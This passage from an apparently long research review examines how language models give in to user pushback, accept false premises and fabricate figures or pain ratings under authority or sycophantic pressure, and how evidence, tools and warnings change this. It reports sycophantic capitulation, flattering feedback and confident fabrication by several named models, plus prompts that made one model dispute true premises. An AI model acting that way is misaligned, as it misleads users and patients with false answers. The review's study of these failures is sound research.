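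The topic of the question made a larger difference. Across all trials, models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, and between 1.8% and 5.5% of the time on other kinds of questions. Many answers about prevalence and risk are numbers or population groups, and a false number or group can sound as plausible as the true one.

GPT-OSS-120B scored all the replies, including its own, and had the lowest rate after a challenge. Its scores agreed well with human labels on 480 trials, but they may be somewhat biased in its favour. An earlier benchmark, *SycEval*, tested three closed models on the same collection of medical questions and found the opposite difference between claims made in the first question and challenges made later. The direction of the difference may depend on the models tested and how researchers count a failure.

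### Does the model simply continue the premise?

The first explanation is that models predict likely text. People who respond to a question like "Who cut the ribbon in 1931?" usually accept that somebody did, so a model should tend to supply a name even if nothing in its training rewarded it for pleasing users.

*Not One Belief* (2026) tested a user's disagreement separately from the particular answer the user proposed, which most earlier tests had combined. For short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Including "1931" in the prompt therefore appears to have a much larger effect than including "I think you're wrong", which gives some support to the idea that the model is continuing the text in front of it.

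The result of the warning prompt for GPT-5 is harder to interpret. The invented detail was still in the prompt, so its presence alone can't have forced the model to elaborate. But a warning also changes what text is likely to come next, so an explanation based on likely text is consistent with either result. That explanation accounts less well for Ping and colleagues' finding that later challenges succeeded far more often than first questions, even though the same false claim was in the prompt both times.

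There may also be more than one behaviour to explain. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven frontier models, comparing each conversation that contained a challenge with the same conversation without it. They ranked the models by how much each shifted when a user asserted the opposite answer, and again by how much each shifted when the user only questioned the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated. A tendency to continue an answer the user has stated can't explain why a model gives in when the user states none.

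### Does training reward agreement?

The second explanation is preference training, in which people or models compare replies and the model is trained to produce more of the preferred kind. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred in a large set of Anthropic preference data. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a correct one.

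This shows that the data rewarded agreement, but not how much of a finished model's behaviour that reward caused. The evidence from models before preference training is mixed. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, but another researcher couldn't reproduce the result on OpenAI's pretrained models. If sycophancy exists before preference training, that training can strengthen it but can't be its only source.

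*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gives a better test by following one chemistry model through its training and telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. This lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage and by 8.7 to 9.2 points after preference optimisation. The model became more vulnerable to pressure during training, but preference data in chemistry may reward correct solutions instead of agreement, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to please users.

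Training models to be warmer could also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to work in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Ping and colleagues. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models often complied with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to object, and that targeted fine-tuning improved how they handled such requests.

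These results are strong evidence that training affects the behaviour, but they don't settle whether human preferences are mainly to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that they are, and measures sycophancy across the training pipeline with tests of factual rebuttals, opinions and social flattery. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on preference data that differed only in whether the preferred replies agreed with the user.

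### Does the model defend its earlier answer?

The third explanation is that one fabrication can lead to several more without any further pressure, because a model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. If a model has made up a mayor's name and the user then asks about the mayor's career, the most natural continuation is an invented biography.

In *HalluHard*, some incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. The chemistry study found that a second turn changed the model's answers much less than asking again from scratch did. Both results fit the idea that earlier text makes a model more likely to keep its answer.

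The same tendency should also protect correct answers, but Ping and colleagues found more failures after a correct answer in four of their five models. An experiment by Huang and Zhang helps explain this. When they placed supporting text in a model's earlier answer, the text steadied the model's position more if nobody challenged that position than if somebody did. A model may therefore keep a mistake that the user accepts and give up a correct answer when the user objects.

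The written reasoning in Ping and colleagues' study is consistent with this. After a challenge, models gave in less than 2% of the time when they spent little of their reasoning re-examining their own answer, and about 77% of the time when re-examination took up more than 40% of it. This doesn't prove that re-examining an answer causes a model to abandon it, because a model already moving towards the user's answer might write more about its supposed mistake. But it is evidence against the idea that models mostly use such reasoning to defend their answers.

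Pressure can also compound. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could reliably answer and found that repeating opinions over several rounds overturned more answers than a single round did. If each challenge independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 30% of the time. Real challenges aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a model that rarely gives in to one challenge may still give in during a long argument.

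### Have models stopped giving in?

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed their answer 46% of the time when a user asked only "are you sure?" Newer models seem to do this much less. Queen and Zou's November 2026 re-test of published findings found that abandoning correct answers when challenged had largely faded in newer models, while praise that follows a user's stated preference had grown.

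News coverage can blur those two findings. In the Russian report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes the second as models increasingly agreeing with users. Readers could take that to mean that models abandon facts more readily, which would be the opposite of the first finding.

A model's tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure can change separately from its tendency to praise work the user likes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a model several personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. The strongly sycophantic persona was the most likely to change a correct answer under pressure. But when users mentioned that they liked a piece of work, the ordinary persona gave more positive feedback about as often as the sycophantic ones did. A developer could therefore stop a model from abandoning correct answers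 without making its feedback more candid.

Ping and colleagues' results don't contradict the re-test either. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the newer ones, gave in after only 0.41% of challenges. In July 2026, most of the ten models in *AusClinBench* (2026) kept correct answers about Australian clinical policy after a one-line challenge, although one gave in on 20% of the challenged items. That experiment can't be reproduced from the benchmark's own materials, so it deserves less weight. Together, these studies are consistent with a large average decline, with some models still performing poorly.

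Other recent work is less reassuring. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covers research by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when challenged. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that several rounds of pushing could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that, according to the university, AI companies have made substantial changes since that study. Whether these results conflict with the re-test depends on which models the researchers used and how long they pushed.

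Huang and Zhang's results suggest that a single verdict on current models would be misleading. On questions with a known answer, one frontier model worked through the problem again and corrected itself when challenged, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these behaviours. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *SycEval*'s headline rate has this problem because it includes changes from wrong to right.

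Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly, gives up a share c of its correct answers when challenged, and corrects a share r of its wrong ones. A challenge to every answer changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)·r − a·c

Suppose a model starts with 90% of its answers correct, and under pushback it abandons 5% of its correct answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. It gains 3 points from corrections and loses 4.5 by giving in, so pushback lowers its accuracy. If it starts at 80% and the other two rates stay the same, it gains 6 points and loses 4, so pushback helps. In experiments on small open models, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that corrections also outweighed giving in once the models had space to reason by writing out full replies.

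Progress on pushback is also weak evidence of progress on false premises, because a model can hold firm when challenged and still interpret an invented laboratory test in its first reply. Some apparent progress may just be stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred less to users also tended to revise their answers less when a source described as trustworthy contradicted them. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score for resisting pressure, but it would also stand by an invented reference after the user searched for it and found nothing.

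## Does evidence still protect a model when the user pushes?

Supplied evidence usually lowers the fabrication rate, and false premises and pushback usually raise it. Researchers need to test evidence and pressure together, because the separate effects don't determine the combined one. Suppose a model fabricates on 40% of neutral questions without documents and 10% with them, and a false premise raises the rate without documents to 60%. When a prompt contains both documents and a false premise, the rate could be 10% if the documents protect the model completely, 30% if the premise adds the same 20 points as before, or 60% if the model ignores the documents once the user states a belief.

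A crossed experiment does this by asking the same questions under every combination of evidence and user stance. With F for the fabrication rate, the protection that evidence gives against pressure is

(F pressed − F neutral, without documents) − (F pressed − F neutral, with documents)

In the example, the protection is 20 points if the last rate is 10%, zero if it is 30% and −30 points if it is 60%. A good experiment also needs documents that lack the answer, several wordings of each kind of pressure, and ordinary questions with true premises. Without the ordinary questions, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Few studies test evidence and pressure in combination, and most of those lack at least one of these parts.

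### Climate findings under sixteen conditions

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested nineteen open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments. The assessments' authors rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to choose the right rating. The study used every combination of four levels of evidence and four user stances.

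The prompt contained either the claim alone or the claim with text added in stages: a summary of the evidence, then a list of research gaps, then the authors' account of their confidence. That account usually includes the rating, so a model only had to read it. The user either stayed neutral, stated a wrong rating as a belief, questioned the right one, or cited researchers who supposedly favoured the wrong one. The wrong rating was always at the far end of the scale. The table shows accuracy when the user cited researchers.

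| Model | Claim only | Evidence summary added | Research gaps added | Authors' confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Mistral and Qwen were right about half the time when the user was neutral and they saw only the claim. User pressure lowered each model's accuracy by more than 40 points, and supplying the full text reversed the drop. For Gemma and Llama, partial evidence lowered accuracy further. A list of research gaps gives some support to a user who calls the evidence weak, and Koneru and colleagues suggest that it allows the model to reinterpret the finding to fit the user's view.

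The correct rating was "high" for 54% of the claims, so a program that always chose "high" would have beaten Gemma and Llama with the full text and nearly matched Qwen. The tiny Gemma 3 270M scored 54.2% on the bare claims with or without pressure, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it would get roughly the same score by always picking the same letter. Qwen2.5 32B did better, scoring 66.5% under pressure when it had the full text.

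These errors are wrong ratings, not fabrications, and the test probably exaggerates the problem. The models could answer only with a letter. *Room to Reconsider* found that when a model has no room to finish reasoning, giving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer. The pressure prompts also ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have followed that instruction without changing their assessment.

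A larger model did respond to the evidence when it reasoned step by step. *SWAY* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet debate questions with supporting or refuting evidence, and varied how strongly the user presupposed an answer. When reasoning this way, the model agreed more often when given supporting evidence and less often when given refuting evidence. Debate questions have no answer key, so this experiment doesn't measure accuracy.

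### False premises with search results

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) reports a small test of four models on 50 myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The prompts presented the user as neutral, sceptical or a firm believer, each with and without one passage from a web collection. With a passage, the models' answers depended much less on what the user believed. For a neutral user, the passage cut Llama 4's acceptance of the myths from 8% to zero but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 8% to 10%, a difference of one myth.

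The passage seems to have protected the models because they followed it instead of the user. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied passages that argued for the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

Documents helped Gemini 3 Flash less when the question assumed a cancer patient's misconception. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that the model ignored or reinforced the false premise in 69% of its answers without documents. The rate was 62% with the four best-matching passages, 52% with every passage collected and 68% with web search. On real search-engine questions with false premises, the rate was between 12% and 18% whatever the evidence, so the model's familiarity with a topic may matter more than the documents. Search may do little for the cancer questions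 because the patient seems to need facts about a treatment, and nothing prompts the model to look up the mistaken belief.

Chatbots with live search also do badly when the question contains an error. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote multiple-choice questions from BBC stories published the same day in February 2026. Four chatbots got 88–96% of the ordinary questions right, but only 19–70% of versions with one subtly altered detail. One altered question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, where the BBC had described the nine people killed.

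A model can answer these questions incorrectly without fabricating anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 78% of the false premises but chose the correct option only 46% of the time, sometimes choosing a wrong one after flagging the problem in its reasoning. Grok 4 detected 59% and chose correctly 70% of the time. The share of false premises that a model accepted is a better measure of fabrication, and it ranged from 20% for Gemini 3 Pro to 64% for GPT-5. Turning search off lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. But the researchers never asked the altered questions without search, so their results can't show how much search protected against false premises.

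Suzgun and colleagues think the models accept the user's version of events and then look for information that fits it. A search engine can reinforce the user's error because it matches pages to the question that contains it. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) addresses this problem by also searching for evidence against a draft answer. With this method, GPT-4o correctly answered about 80% of a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 71–74% with two other retrieval methods.

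Reasoning may help as well. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia, some with false premises, with and without retrieved documents. Reasoning models were more reliable when a premise was false, when the search returned the wrong page and when a document contradicted what the model had learned.

### A transcript that cannot contain the answer

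In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) studied evidence that contains nothing relevant. They used recordings of 51 people reading unrelated sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. Each person also rated their pain aloud at intervals. The models saw only a transcript of one utterance and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain.

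To check that the sentences carried no information about pain, De and Pavuluri trained the same simple classifier separately on the sound of the recordings and on the words. Its AUROC was 0.62 on the sound and 0.49, about chance, on the words. They call this proof, but one simple classifier's failure can't rule out every possible clue. The speakers read standard sentences in random order, which is a stronger reason to think the words contain no clues.

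Seven models first rated 163 of these transcripts under three cooperative prompts. The first prompt said that abstaining was fully acceptable. The second asked for the exact words that indicated pain and suggested considering abstention if there were none. The third did neither. Six of the models abstained at least 97% of the time under all three prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, abstained 91% of the time under the first prompt and 58% of the time under the third.

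For each answer, De and Pavuluri also computed a score for unjustified confidence,

stated confidence × max(0, 1 − H/2.61)

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the model's probabilities for the ten ratings, and 2.61 is the entropy of the real ratings. A model that spreads its probability at least as widely as the real ratings scores zero, and one that is certain of a single number scores 1. Llama averaged 0.025 with permission to abstain, 0.031 when asked for evidence and 0.159 with neither, so the request for evidence worked almost as well as permission. When speakers had said their rating aloud, all seven models reported it correctly at least 94% of the time, so they weren't simply declining everything.

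The pressure tests used one uninformative transcript from each of the 51 speakers. In the authority framing, the model was told that a physician urgently needed a rating. In the false-premise framing, it was told that intake notes showed significant pain, and the user asked it to confirm the level. In the sycophantic framing, the user suggested a rating of about 8 out of 10. De and Pavuluri wrote three wordings of each framing. They counted an answer as a confident fabrication if the model gave a rating with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

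| Model | Abstained, cooperative | Abstained, authority (range over wordings) | Confident fabrication, authority | Confident fabrication, sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% | 0% |
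| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% | 99% |

De and Pavuluri's conclusion that only Gemini and Llama confidently fabricate holds for the authority framing, but GPT-4o mini did so more often than Gemini when the user suggested a number. *Not One Belief* found that the answer a user proposes influences models much more than the user's disagreement does, which fits the results for Llama and GPT-4o mini but not Gemini. With the false premise, no model's rate exceeded 16%.

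The pressure tests left out the transcripts in which speakers gave a rating, so they don't show whether evidence protects a model when the user pushes. A test of that would check whether a model keeps a spoken rating of 3 when a doctor suggests 8.

### One wording is not enough

GPT-5.2 abstained on only 18% of the transcripts under one authority wording, all of them under another, and about 53% under the third, a figure calculated from the average. Testing only one wording could therefore have suggested either a collapse or perfect resistance. De and Pavuluri say the collapse did not recur, which is true of a drop that large, but a smaller drop did recur. The same calculation gives Claude Haiku 4.5 abstention rates of 29%, 87% and 100% across the three wordings.

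De and Pavuluri tested 51 transcripts but only three wordings of authority pressure. More transcripts would not have made up for having so few wordings. All 51 are equally uninformative and the models ran at temperature zero, so a wording that gets an answer for one transcript is likely to get one for many others. The wording they print includes the phrase "refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". The others may forbid abstaining less firmly, but De and Pavuluri didn't test which words made the difference.

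A model that abstains less often also isn't necessarily fabricating more. GPT-5.2 gave a rating in about 43% of the authority trials, but confidently in only 1%. Its average stated confidence when it answered was 0.27, and in a follow-up that varied the patient's ethnicity, it gave the lowest possible rating every time. This is closer to protesting the request than to inventing a rating. By contrast, at least one model under authority pressure gave the transcript "10 inches" a pain score of 10 with complete confidence.

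A hedged rating can still do harm. If a hospital's software stores the score without the model's stated confidence, a doctor will see a 1 and may take it as a report of mild pain. The stated confidence may also differ from the model's internal uncertainty.

### Figures that only a tool can supply

Another way to protect a model is to let it report only figures that a tool has calculated. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested this with software for planning the insertion of genes into the human genome. Their 70 test items are 40 planning goals and 30 questions that a model should decline. Every goal requires the same six quantities, for a total of 240 figures per model. A model can't know these quantities, such as the expected number of unintended insertion sites, without a calculation.

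The ordinary prompt created pressure for exact figures by telling the model to fill in all six fields. A second prompt warned against fabrication. In a third condition, the models worked through the same 40 goals with the tools.

| Model | Fabricated, ordinary prompt | Fabricated, with warning | Fabricated, with tools | Fields resolved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
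| Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion parameters) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models also filled in 90–100% of the fields for the 30 questions they should have declined.

The zeros in the tool column largely result from the definition of fabrication and the design of the software. Ali and colleagues count a figure as fabricated if the model states it as fact and no tool call produced it, and their software accepts a figure into its results only if a tool produced it. They also compared the reported figures with direct calls to the tools and found no mismatches, but testing 40 goals per model can't rule them out. The protection ends once the software sends its results to another program as ordinary data, because that program can change them.

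A figure from a tool can still be wrong. One of the tools predicts how active an inserted gene will be. In validation, its predictions correlated at 0.57 with measured activity, but a comparable model reached only about 0.16 with the data the service uses by default. The service marks such predictions as unvalidated. A chatbot that copied the number without that label would mislead the user without fabricating anything.

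The zeros in the warning column are more informative, because those models could have fabricated and didn't. Ali and colleagues calculate that 0 fabrications in 240 quantities is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%, if the six quantities in each plan are treated as independent. By a comparable calculation, 0 of 40 plans is compatible with up to about 9% of plans containing a fabrication. The developers also wrote the goals, prompts and scoring rules, and they tested no frontier model.

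### What the safeguards cost on answerable questions

The warning in the *PEN-STACK* test appears to have no downside because no figure could be answered without a tool, so refusing everything was the right strategy. The test therefore couldn't show whether the warning also makes models refuse questions they could answer. The test of the warning that helped GPT-5 with invented clinical details has the same limitation.

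Wang and colleagues used automatic tuning to find prompts that made Gemini 3 Flash better at correcting false premises about cancer, then measured the drawback by trying the same prompts on cancer questions with true premises. The last column of the table combines the two results, assuming that 13% of questions have a false premise, the share they found in 100 real chatbot questions.

| Prompt | Web search | False premise fully corrected | True premise left alone | Handled well overall |
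|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | No | 29% | 100% | 91% |
| Plain question | Yes | 29% | 100% | 91% |
| Tuned on false premises only | No | 97% | 21% | 31% |
| Tuned on false premises only | Yes | 91% | 62% | 66% |
| Tuned on both kinds | No | 50% | 96% | 90% |
| Tuned on both kinds | Yes | 45% | 96% | 89% |

Without search, the prompt tuned only on false premises led the model to catch nearly all of them, but also to dispute most of the true ones. It would be the better choice only if missing a false premise were about eight times as bad as disputing a true one, as it might be for a dangerous belief about cancer treatment. With web search, the model disputed far fewer true premises under this prompt, probably because it could confirm them. Search did not improve results with the plain prompt, so in this test it helped only when something prompted the model to check the premise. The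 figures depend on Gemini's judgement of its own replies, and the researchers did not validate that judgement on the cancer questions.

In the pain experiment, models given permission to decline still reported nearly all of the spoken ratings. That task was very easy, though, and avoiding wrong answers can mean losing more correct ones on harder questions. In the SimpleQA experiment on stated scoring rules, the consistency check removed many wrong answers but also some right ones. The pain experiment did not test permission to decline together with the pressure prompts, so its value under pressure is unknown.

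Requiring a citation is weak protection if nothing checks the citation. Every prompt in the pain experiment, including the pressure prompts, included a request for the part of the transcript that supported the rating, and Gemini and Llama still fabricated confidently. A script could reject a quotation that isn't in the transcript, but it would accept "10 inches" as evidence of severe pain because the transcript contains those words.

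Weak models obtain fewer of the numbers that tools can supply. In the configuration that Ali and colleagues tested, tools could supply numbers for only four of the six quantities and returned "unknown" for the other two. Nemotron obtained all four numbers for 34 of the 40 goals and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 30, but Qwen, the small model, did so for only one. Someone using Qwen with these tools would be protected from invented figures but would get few real ones.

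Sufficient evidence works without requiring the model to refuse more, but only if the model accepts that evidence over its own first answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model resist users can weaken its ability to do this. It tests how four small open models respond when the user proposes a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", and when the prompt supplies real evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.
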